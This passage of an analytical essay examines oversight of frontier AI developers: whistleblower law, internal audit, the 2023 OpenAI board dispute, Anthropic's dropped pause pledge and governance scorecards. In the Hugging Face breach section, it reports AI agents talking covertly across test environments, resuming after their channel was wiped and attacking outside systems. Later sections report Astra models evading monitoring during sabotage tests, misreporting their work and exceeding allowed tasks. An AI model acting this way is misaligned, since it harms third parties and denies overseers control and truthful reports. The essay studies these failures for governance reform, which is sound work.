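An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore lose their anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law. To count as catastrophic, a risk must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. LawAI contrasts this with existing New York law, which protects reports of a significant danger to even one person. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for these companies, although a successful lawsuit could cost them more.

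If an employee files a report just after a quarterly update, directors might not see it for three months, and the company could release the model in the meantime. Companies are free to pass on urgent reports immediately, and it would make sense for boards to insist that they do. SB 53 doesn't specify who should run the reporting channel. Schuett suggests that internal audit act as a contact point for whistleblowers, which would give the job to people who don't answer to management but can still keep sensitive information inside the company.

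Employees can instead go to California's attorney general, but the office needs someone who can assess a claim that, say, a model has escaped its developer's control. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that the office was hiring an AI expert, and suggests that American employees might take their concerns to Europe if they can't find an expert authority at home.

### AI tools for directors and auditors

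Overseers could also search for problems themselves, using AI. A tool could read every test log, incident report and board paper, and flag any inconsistencies between them. In the example above, it could have checked all 120 results before the releases, instead of 40 afterwards. It would also save staff from repeated requests for documents. Employees might be more willing to let a tool search their messages and report only suspected problems than to let a person read everything.

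The main objection is that the tool may share the faults of the system it checks. A developer would probably want to use its own model, for convenience and security. If that model fails to detect that an answer would help someone make a weapon, a copy of it may well rate the answer as safe. As with two evaluations that use the same method, a second check adds little if it misses the same problems. A copy would be a particularly poor choice if the worry is that the model is deliberately deceiving its developer.

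A model from another company might have different blind spots, though perhaps not very different if both companies trained their models on similar data. Using it could also reveal secrets to a competitor. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* raises the problem of an "infinite regress", since any automated audit tool needs oversight of its own.

The regress is less serious if the tool does work that people can check. Anyone can confirm that a figure in a board paper differs from the one in a test log, but it is much harder to confirm an AI's judgement that a model is safe. Auditors could also plant 50 errors in a set of records and count how many the tool finds. A good score would justify some confidence, but only about the kinds of error the auditors planted. Directors would still need to ask their own questions, because a tool that reports no discrepancies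 can easily make them complacent.

### Evidence that internal audit works

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, less fraud, better financial performance and lower perceived risk. The finding on perceived risk is ambiguous, because managers may feel safer after an audit whether or not it fixed anything. The closest evidence to AI is a 2012 finding by Steinbart and colleagues that information technology audits could improve a company's information security.

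These findings probably apply best to the parts of a developer that resemble other companies. Auditors already know how to check who had access to a file or whether a committee received a paper, and they can compare the financial records that fraud leaves with established accounting rules. But Schuett notes that there was no established method for auditing frontier AI, and experts still disagree about what makes a good test for dangerous abilities. The evidence therefore gives much less reason to expect internal auditors to catch a flawed evaluation than a missing report.

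The design studies also don't test how people would behave under the proposal. Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* bases its ratings on professional standards and examples from elsewhere. Nobody has shown that auditors at a developer would stay independent just before a valuable launch, or that safety staff would speak frankly to them. A company could measure whether information improved by comparing how many serious results reached directors on time and intact before and after it set up the audit team. It would be harder to find out whether better-informed directors made different decisions.

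## What happened when oversight was put under pressure

A few real disputes give some idea of what overseers do when acting on bad news would be expensive. The best documented is from November 2023, when the OpenAI board dismissed Sam Altman, because several of the people involved later testified about it under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Most of what outsiders know about the later cases comes from the companies.

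### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole company, and its strongest power was to dismiss the chief executive, even if investors lost money as a result.

The directors often knew little about the business. Helen Toner, a director, testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that this didn't surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed. The concerns that led to Altman's dismissal came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who was also a director. He testified that he spent about a year gathering evidence for directors that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying", according to RTÉ.

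Other insiders described similar behaviour. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the board doubted it could trust what Altman told it, and had heard that other people at the company were copying his dishonesty. She also described growing doubts about whether the board was really overseeing the business when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

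Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The trial was a favourable setting for his critics, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used their testimony to attack Altman's credibility. But four insiders made similar complaints, so the complaints are hard to dismiss as one person's grudge.

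The board dismissed Altman on November 17 and told the public only that he hadn't been "consistently candid" and that it had lost confidence in him. Good Morning America reported that nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and for Altman to return. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, announced that it had hired Altman and Greg Brockman to run a new AI department. Altman was chief executive again four days after the dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. Of the directors who had dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed.

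The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion and had described their reasons accurately in public, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

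This is useful evidence, with two reservations. OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes. The two directors who oversaw the review, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, also owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, so it would have been awkward for them to find that the settlement was a mistake.

If the review is right, the episode tested whether directors could trust their chief executive, not whether a board could stop a dangerous model. Directors would need that trust to make such a decision too, because if they can't believe him, they can't rely on what he tells them about safety.

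### Why the dismissal didn't last

Altman's alleged lack of candour may explain why the directors dismissed him, but not why they had to reverse that decision. If everything Sutskever told them was true, they had good reason to dismiss Altman and still couldn't enforce the dismissal.

Another explanation is that the board communicated badly. WilmerHale found that it had acted in a hurry and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond. The directors didn't expect the dismissal to destabilise the company. McCauley and her colleagues then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing an "evil coup". Staff who had heard little from the board had few reasons to take its side. More of them might have done so if the board had had a written case and a successor they respected.

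The third explanation is that the board had legal authority but too little leverage. It could dismiss Altman but couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he never demanded Altman's return, though the company did prepare to hire OpenAI's staff if necessary, according to ABC7 News. In a message to staff on his return, which OpenAI published, Altman thanked Microsoft's leaders for being "ready to welcome all of us". That offer put pressure on the board without any demand from Nadella, because employees could threaten to leave with little risk to themselves.

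The board probably failed because it both communicated badly and lacked leverage. Its silence helped turn the staff against it, and Microsoft's offer to hire them meant the board could not hold out without their support. Nobody knows how the staff would have responded to a well-explained dismissal, so it is hard to say which problem mattered more. Reformers who blame communication will want boards to prepare better, but those who blame leverage will doubt that preparation can be enough.

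The directors' defeat was only partial. Altman stayed off the board until March 2024, and the review led to a stronger policy on conflicts of interest and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. But Microsoft, the investor whose offer had weakened the directors, gained a non-voting observer on the board, which brought it closer to the board's discussions.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

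Anthropic's scaling policy, its version of a safety framework, used to commit the company to pause if its safeguards weren't adequate for the dangers of its models. A new version dropped that pledge on February 24, 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, those with weaker protections would set the pace of development. This argument has some merit, because a pause by one company doesn't make a rival's model any safer, and the company that pauses may lose the money and influence it needs for safety research.

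But a pledge to pause matters most when a rival is close. A company with a comfortable lead loses little by stopping for three months, so the new condition removes the promise when commercial pressure is strongest. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner says of the whole industry that all the companies claim to want to develop AI the right way, but it is unclear whether the public can trust them to do so with a competitor "breathing down their neck".

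The revision is ambiguous evidence about governance. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the directors presumably agreed to the change. But there seems to be no public account of how they voted or what the trustees advised. The trust's appointees didn't become a majority of the board until April, so the case can't show what a board with a trust-appointed majority would have done.

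Anthropic changed the policy openly before acting on the new terms, so it didn't break its promise. That is better than quietly ignoring the old text. But the pledge lasted only as long as the company was willing to keep it, and an overseer could not have enforced it during a close race because it no longer existed.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is supposed to oversee how the company both develops and releases models. The most serious known failure of the company's oversight system happened during development, in the summer of 2026. Not For Private Gain put together a timeline of it, largely from OpenAI's own disclosures.

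| Date in 2026 | What the AI agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| From May 12 | Exchanged messages between test environments that should have been separate | Noticed the messages in May but missed their significance |
| June 27 | Continued their suspicious activity | Linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping "was not required" |
| July 4 | Crashed an internal server | Patched and rebuilt it, wiping the agents' message board |
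| July 7 | Soon found another way to communicate | Resumed the cybersecurity evaluations |
| Mid-July | Broke into Hugging Face over a weekend, in more than 17,000 separate actions | Took about a week to realise that OpenAI's models were responsible |

About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. They copied private code from Hugging Face and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

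The pattern is easier to see in hindsight, and in May a few odd messages may have looked like a harmless fault. The decisions of June 27 and July 7 are harder to excuse, because by then staff had linked the activity to a particular evaluation, and pausing an internal test would not have disappointed any customers. One employee later admitted that related incidents had "been happening for a while", which may be why nobody was alarmed, since people get used to warnings that keep turning out to be harmless.

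OpenAI also didn't monitor these evaluations with its tools for reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces while working on a task. The company explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, such as large training runs and the use of models by its own staff. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, calls the breach a "foreseeable governance failure" because OpenAI had chosen the test, the conditions and which safeguards to leave out.

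The public record doesn't show whether the SSC knew about any of these warnings, and this is its most important gap. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, it promised in its *Update on safety and security practices* that company leaders would brief members on safety evaluations for major releases. Briefings tied to releases could easily leave out problems in an internal test. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee's part-time members.

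OpenAI needs a better route for warnings if nobody told the committee. That won't help if the committee was told and let the tests continue, because the problem was then the members' judgement or their willingness to use their authority. OpenAI hasn't said which happened, only that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident.

### Investigations from outside

OpenAI brought in METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, also reported on the incident. Both groups had much better access than outsiders usually get, but only because OpenAI granted it. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher who was METR's technical contact, later wrote with two colleagues that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was making up the policies for it along the way.

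Congress began its own inquiries in September. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, accused OpenAI of redacting important details and of recklessly continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour. He demanded answers to 16 questions by October 1, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. The article also cites Reuters reporting that the agents had used more than ten other websites to communicate without permission.

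In another case, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company took far too long to tell his government. Outsiders therefore had reason to doubt that they had heard about every incident, and an overseer who relied on OpenAI's first account of the breach would have known only part of what happened.

### Who ordered OpenAI's pauses?

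OpenAI stopped several kinds of work after the breach, and news reports sometimes describe them as a single pause. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume.

On August 7, OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra, a new model that hadn't been involved in the breach, that didn't meet new security requirements, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, the company had concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework.

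On August 18 the company announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until August 28. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

A written rule probably explains part of this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown on Astra. The framework requires adequate safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, even if the company has no plans to release it. But OpenAI had put off defining those safeguards until a later update, which it hadn't written when Astra arrived, so managers had to work out what would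 allow them to resume.

The breach must have mattered too, although OpenAI gave different impressions of how much. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its post that day began with the incident and the evidence about Astra. These statements are compatible if the company was already worried about its models and the breach made the work more urgent. After the breach, safety experts had signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of development, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used similar language when he announced the pause. The company was clearly aware of the pressure, but that doesn't prove it would have continued development without that pressure.

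None of OpenAI's three posts about these decisions, including *Path to Astra* (2026), mentions the board or the SSC. The committee may have approved every step, or even insisted on some. But the decisions seem more likely to have come from management, because a company under this much criticism had good reason to publicize its independent overseers if they had played a large part.

OpenAI was much clearer about who should stop an individual run in future. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. On June 27, the responders let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new procedure pausing would have been the default. This change may matter more than the two-week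 pause, provided that staff follow the procedure even when the run is expensive and similar alerts have repeatedly been false.

The incidents continued. In late September, OpenAI again temporarily halted training of some of its most advanced models after further security concerns.

### One model released and another shelved

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, a few days after confirming that the model had reached the Critical level. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised limits, but that its reasoning had become harder to monitor. The model was less likely to write down incriminating information, and could sometimes avoid detection when testers asked it to sabotage a task.

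Reasonable overseers could disagree about this release. OpenAI argued that better behaviour and wider monitoring made up for the lost visibility. A sceptical director might have replied that some of the evidence for better behaviour came from reading the same kind of reasoning that had become less revealing. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone on the SSC raised this objection.

Paul Christiano joined the committee six days after the release. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he remains a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In that job, he must stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He added to the committee's expertise, but arrived too late for the summer's biggest decisions.

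On September 28, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company confirmed the decision a day before its annual developer conference. The model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of whether it behaved as people wanted. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do.

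Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from giving up as soon as it meets an obstacle. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays Jain's interview with The Wall Street Journal, GPT-6.1 had become less "lazy" but not safe enough. It was also better than earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help, so by cancelling the release OpenAI gave up a product that customers would probably have paid for. The loss was limited, because the company had released two other models the week before and promised more soon.

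The reports attribute the decision to "the company", and an executive explained it publicly. My best guess is therefore that management made the decision, but the SSC may have asked for it privately.

| Decision | Who made it, on the public evidence | Pressure from elsewhere | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss Altman, 2023 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Evidence from insiders | WilmerHale's full report |
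| Reinstate him | The board, in a settlement | Staff letter and Microsoft's job offer | How much each of these mattered |
| Drop Anthropic's pledge to pause | Anthropic's board, if it followed its own policy | Competition | The vote and the trustees' advice |
| Delay two OpenAI models before May 2026 | The SSC, by formal request | None known | Which models, and why |
| Continue the cyber evaluations in June and July | OpenAI's staff | None known | Whether the SSC knew of the warnings |
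| Pause training in August | Probably management, partly under a written rule | The breach and calls to slow down | Who approved it, and any SSC role |
| Release GPT-6 Astra | Probably management, under the usual procedure | Competition | What the SSC asked for |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably management | Scrutiny after the breaches | Whether the SSC requested it |

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

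Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They responded with a public letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In it, they argue that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to discuss safety openly or work with outside experts.

They gave an account of each case. Korbak had dealt with METR during the investigation and believed he had followed the company's policies as they stood. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He wrote that he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and asked the IT department to end her access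 when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and she later accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press about a less readable type of model.

OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust beyond anything in the letter but gave no details. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and repeated its commitment to bring in outside assessors. A spokesperson had already told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI fully agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to TRT Haber.

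Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers in April 2024 over alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on controlling superintelligent AI and was an ally of Sutskever. These dismissals might suggest that OpenAI tends to remove people it finds inconvenient, but they might also reflect that safety researchers handle sensitive material and talk to outsiders more than most employees do.

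Both sides have an interest in their own version, and outsiders can't judge the alleged breach without seeing the evidence. The researchers say the rules were still taking shape during the investigation, while OpenAI calls its policies clear. That disagreement should be fairly easy to settle, because the text of the policies and the dates staff received them would show whose account is closer to the truth.

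The dismissals could weaken oversight even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Employees who aren't sure what they may share may refuse to answer even an assessor's permitted questions. California's SB 53 may not help much, because it protects certain reports made inside the company or to public authorities, and METR is neither part of the company nor a public authority. If the SSC wants frank information from staff, it has a strong reason to examine the evidence itself and tell employees what they may share. There is no public sign of whether it has done so.

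### What a handful of cases can prove

Employees had a large influence in these cases, but not always in the same direction. In 2023 they helped to reverse the board's decision. In 2026, according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow frontier development. A board that needs its staff's support may therefore find it easier to delay a model than to dismiss a popular chief executive, though well-paid staff might also object to a long delay.

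The two periods also differ in whether management resisted. Altman fought his dismissal and won, whereas in August and September 2026 management announced the pauses itself and defended them in public. These later cases show that a developer will sometimes make real sacrifices for safety, but not that the SSC could force an unwilling chief executive to make them.

The cases aren't a fair sample, either. Nearly all of them come from one company, and outsiders learn about oversight when it fails badly, when a company chooses to announce a decision, or when someone sues. The SSC's two formal delays became public only because of Musk's lawsuit, and without it the committee would look as if it had never intervened. There may be other unreported successes, as well as failures that caused no visible harm, so we can't calculate a success rate from the known cases.

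A single case can still disprove a general claim. Events have disproved the claims that a legal power to dismiss a chief executive is enough to control a company and that commercial pressure always prevents a developer from shelving a model. Showing that a particular structure caused a good decision is much harder.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the SSC really constrains management and a 50 percent chance that management decides alone. After a summer of embarrassing breaches, a company might well shelve a badly behaved model either way. If the chance of shelving it is 60 percent with a strong committee and 50 percent without one, learning that the model was shelved raises the person's estimate that the committee is strong only from 50 to about 55 percent.

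Now suppose minutes surfaced showing that the committee had blocked a model management wanted to release. If the chance of such a record is 20 percent with a strong committee and 2 percent with a weak one, the probability that the committee is strong rises to about 91 percent. This second kind of evidence is far more informative, but companies rarely publish it.

The agreements with the attorneys general require OpenAI to report yearly on its mission. The Not For Private Gain campaigners have asked it to say in that report when the committee demanded safeguards or delayed a release, how staff told the committee about incidents, and what the committee did in response. A list of dates, with who objected and what changed, would be enough, and OpenAI could provide it without revealing how its models work.

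## Scorecards and expert surveys of governance

Most developers publish nothing like that list, so outsiders comparing their governance must rely mainly on the documents companies release. Several groups have used these documents to score developers, and researchers have asked experts which measures they expect to work.

### SaferAI's study of 12 safety frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that researches AI risk management, published a detailed scorecard in December 2025. It covered the 12 companies that had published a safety framework, fulfilling a promise linked to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) make leading models. The other seven are Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Naver, Cohere, Magic and G42, which works closely with the government of the United Arab Emirates.

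The researchers took 65 criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. The researchers scored 12 companies on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A 0 means the practice is absent from the company's framework, and a 50 means the framework covers it moderately well but with important gaps. The researchers weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was, and each area made up a quarter of the total.

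One researcher did the first scoring for three of the areas and another did it for governance. Two others then checked that the scorers had treated the companies consistently. The researchers read only the frameworks and ignored reports on individual models, partly because large companies publish more of these reports. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". SaferAI also published its reasons for every score, in more than 100,000 words, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

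The overall scores run from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI got 33 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent.

The gap is widest in governance, where the median score is 20 percent and a company that copied every best practice would score 75 percent. In risk analysis, the same company would score only 39 percent. SaferAI suggests that good governance practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them, whereas good methods for analysing frontier risks may not exist yet. That seems plausible, but the 75 percent combines clauses that no company has used together. If one company had G42's risk committee, OpenAI's advisory group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, they might duplicate one another's work or leave it unclear who decides.

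| Feature of governance | Highest scores | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver 90%, Anthropic 25% | 10% or less |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%; Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25% | 0% |
| Risk committee within management | G42 90%, Meta 25% | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50%; Anthropic and G42 25% | 10% or less |
| Oversight body besides the board | Anthropic 75%, Google DeepMind 10% | 0% |

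SaferAI counted three companies as having a board-level risk committee, including Anthropic, whose board had no such committee at the time. Naver matched OpenAI's score of 90 percent because of the power its policy gives the board, but its framework as a whole scored 10 percent, the second-lowest total. A board may have strong decision-making power on paper but little to base its decisions on.

Governance also decides first place. On the other three areas alone, OpenAI would average about 33 percent and Anthropic about 29 percent.

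### From a sentence to a score

The internal audit criterion shows how much judgement goes into a score. Microsoft wrote that its framework was subject to its usual corporate procedures, "including independent internal audit". The scorers gave Microsoft 50 percent because they accepted that this was a real audit function but couldn't tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks and safeguards or only check that staff had followed procedure.

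G42 committed to independent internal audits of its compliance with its policy. It scored 25 percent because such audits don't test whether the policy works. xAI scored 10 percent for promising to review its own adherence regularly, without mentioning independence. OpenAI, Meta and five other companies scored zero.

Another reader could easily rate G42 above Microsoft, since G42 made a specific promise about its AI policy and Microsoft mentioned a general procedure. If the 20 governance criteria counted equally, raising G42 from 25 to 50 percent on one of them would add about 0.3 points to its overall score. One such dispute hardly matters, but Anthropic and OpenAI are only a point apart, so four disputes that all went the same way could change which company comes first.

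G42's result, third overall and second on governance, also needs more caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as SaferAI disclosed. A company that drafts its policy with help from the people who wrote the checklist will probably score well, whether or not it manages risk better.

### Whether companies do what they wrote

A company's practices can be better than its framework suggests. Engineers may run careful checks that the policy doesn't mention, and lawyers may have advised leaving them out because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published commitments. SaferAI still scored the text, reasoning that outsiders can't hold a company to a practice it hasn't disclosed.

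A framework can also make a company look better than its conduct. xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the report that normally contains them. Its draft framework had set specific limits for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published in August 2025, dropped those limits. SaferAI also worries that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong promises for the sake of their reputation. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the leading five, perhaps because it is easier to promise strict safeguards for a model that is unlikely to need them.

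Some changes in wording are hard to interpret. An earlier Google DeepMind framework named three internal councils that might review a model. The next version replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and the company's score fell. The same councils may still do the same work, but outsiders no longer know whom to ask about it.

The promise to publish a framework is easy to check. About a year and a half after the Seoul summit, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 20 companies that had signed the summit's commitments and 12 that had published a policy. Mistral and Zhipu, now Z.ai, were among the signatories that had not published one.

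*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on an earlier set of promises, made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The researchers had trouble deciding what counted as keeping a promise, because the wording was often vague and the government had set up no way to monitor compliance. They relied on public information, so a low score could mean that a company broke its promises or that it kept them without saying so publicly.

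OpenAI's 83 percent in the White House study is compatible with its 33 percent in SaferAI's. The White House study measured whether OpenAI had kept some fairly loose promises, while SaferAI compared OpenAI's promises with those a well-run company in a dangerous industry would make. A company that promises little can therefore score well in the first study and poorly in the second.

### The AI Safety Index

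The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and it covers more than written policy. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. Its staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to June 3, and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best from A+ to F. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

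No company did better than C+. The table compares the index with SaferAI's results for the five companies that appear in both.

| Company | SaferAI overall | Index overall | SaferAI governance | Index governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) | 35% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) | 12% | C- |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) | 15% | D+ |
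| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) | 16% | F |

Of the other four companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got D- overall, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The letter grades exaggerate small differences. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave OpenAI 2.31 points and a C+. In the new edition, seven months later, OpenAI scored 0.03 points lower and dropped a grade. xAI's score fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65, but the new edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and for the first time xAI didn't return the questionnaire. Answering the questionnaire is one of the indicators. Another is endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe, so the index measures a company's policy views as well as its conduct.

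The index also uses "governance" more narrowly than SaferAI's study does. Three of the four indicators in its governance section concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers the company's legal structure. Risk committees and audits come mainly under safety frameworks. Anthropic's B for governance is therefore very little evidence of whether its board could stop a release.

The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades. The reviewers want OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and they couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They also compared whistleblowing policies with what had happened to people who spoke up, and found that the two didn't match at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the company was enforcing an agreement that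 barred someone from criticising it. SaferAI's method can't detect a gap like that because it assesses only the written policies.

Some disagreements also appear in the comments but not in the average grades. One reviewer thought Anthropic's weakening of its pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic got the best grade for its framework, a B-. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts broadly agreed on that B- or split between an A and a D.

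### Do the rankings agree?

SaferAI and the index both rank Anthropic first overall, OpenAI second and xAI last of the five companies. They differ only on the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, which SaferAI scored one point apart, so that difference means little. On governance, both again rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they put the other three in opposite order. SaferAI ranks xAI ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, partly because xAI's framework promised to protect whistleblowers, while the index ranks xAI last.

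This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Future of Life Institute's own experts graded the safety frameworks, but they used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. If SaferAI overlooked a policy clause, the index may have too. The dates also differ. SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, before the February 2026 rewrite. It updated its ratings in July 2026, so the December figures are no longer its latest.

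A company's score can depend more on the choice of standard than on anything the company does. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, gave Google DeepMind 75 percent for its response to the British government's guidance on AI safety, before the company had published a framework. After it published one, SaferAI gave it 20 percent. The score fell because the standards differed, not because the company had become far more careless. The British guidance covered a wide range of policies, such as how a company controls its training data, while SaferAI assessed only the framework, against an ideal that it doesn't expect any company to meet yet.

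Anthropic and OpenAI have probably written down more about their governance than the other leading developers. How the rest rank depends heavily on what the scorers chose to count, and neither scorecard can show how much governance would be enough.

### What experts expected to work

Expert surveys instead collect opinions on whether a measure would reduce risk if companies adopted it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts who worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four for the measures closest to governance.

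| Measure | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of how a company runs its tests | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 59–79% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% |

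Most of the experts agreed that governance structures would be effective, but between 21 and 41 percent, depending on the kind of risk, did not. Hardly any of the experts thought the structures were infeasible.

Reformers can't use the survey to choose between governance structures, because its single item on governance combined board risk committees, chief risk officers, rules requiring several people to authorise a decision, ethics boards and internal audit teams. An expert who thought highly of internal audit but considered ethics boards useless had to give one answer for both.

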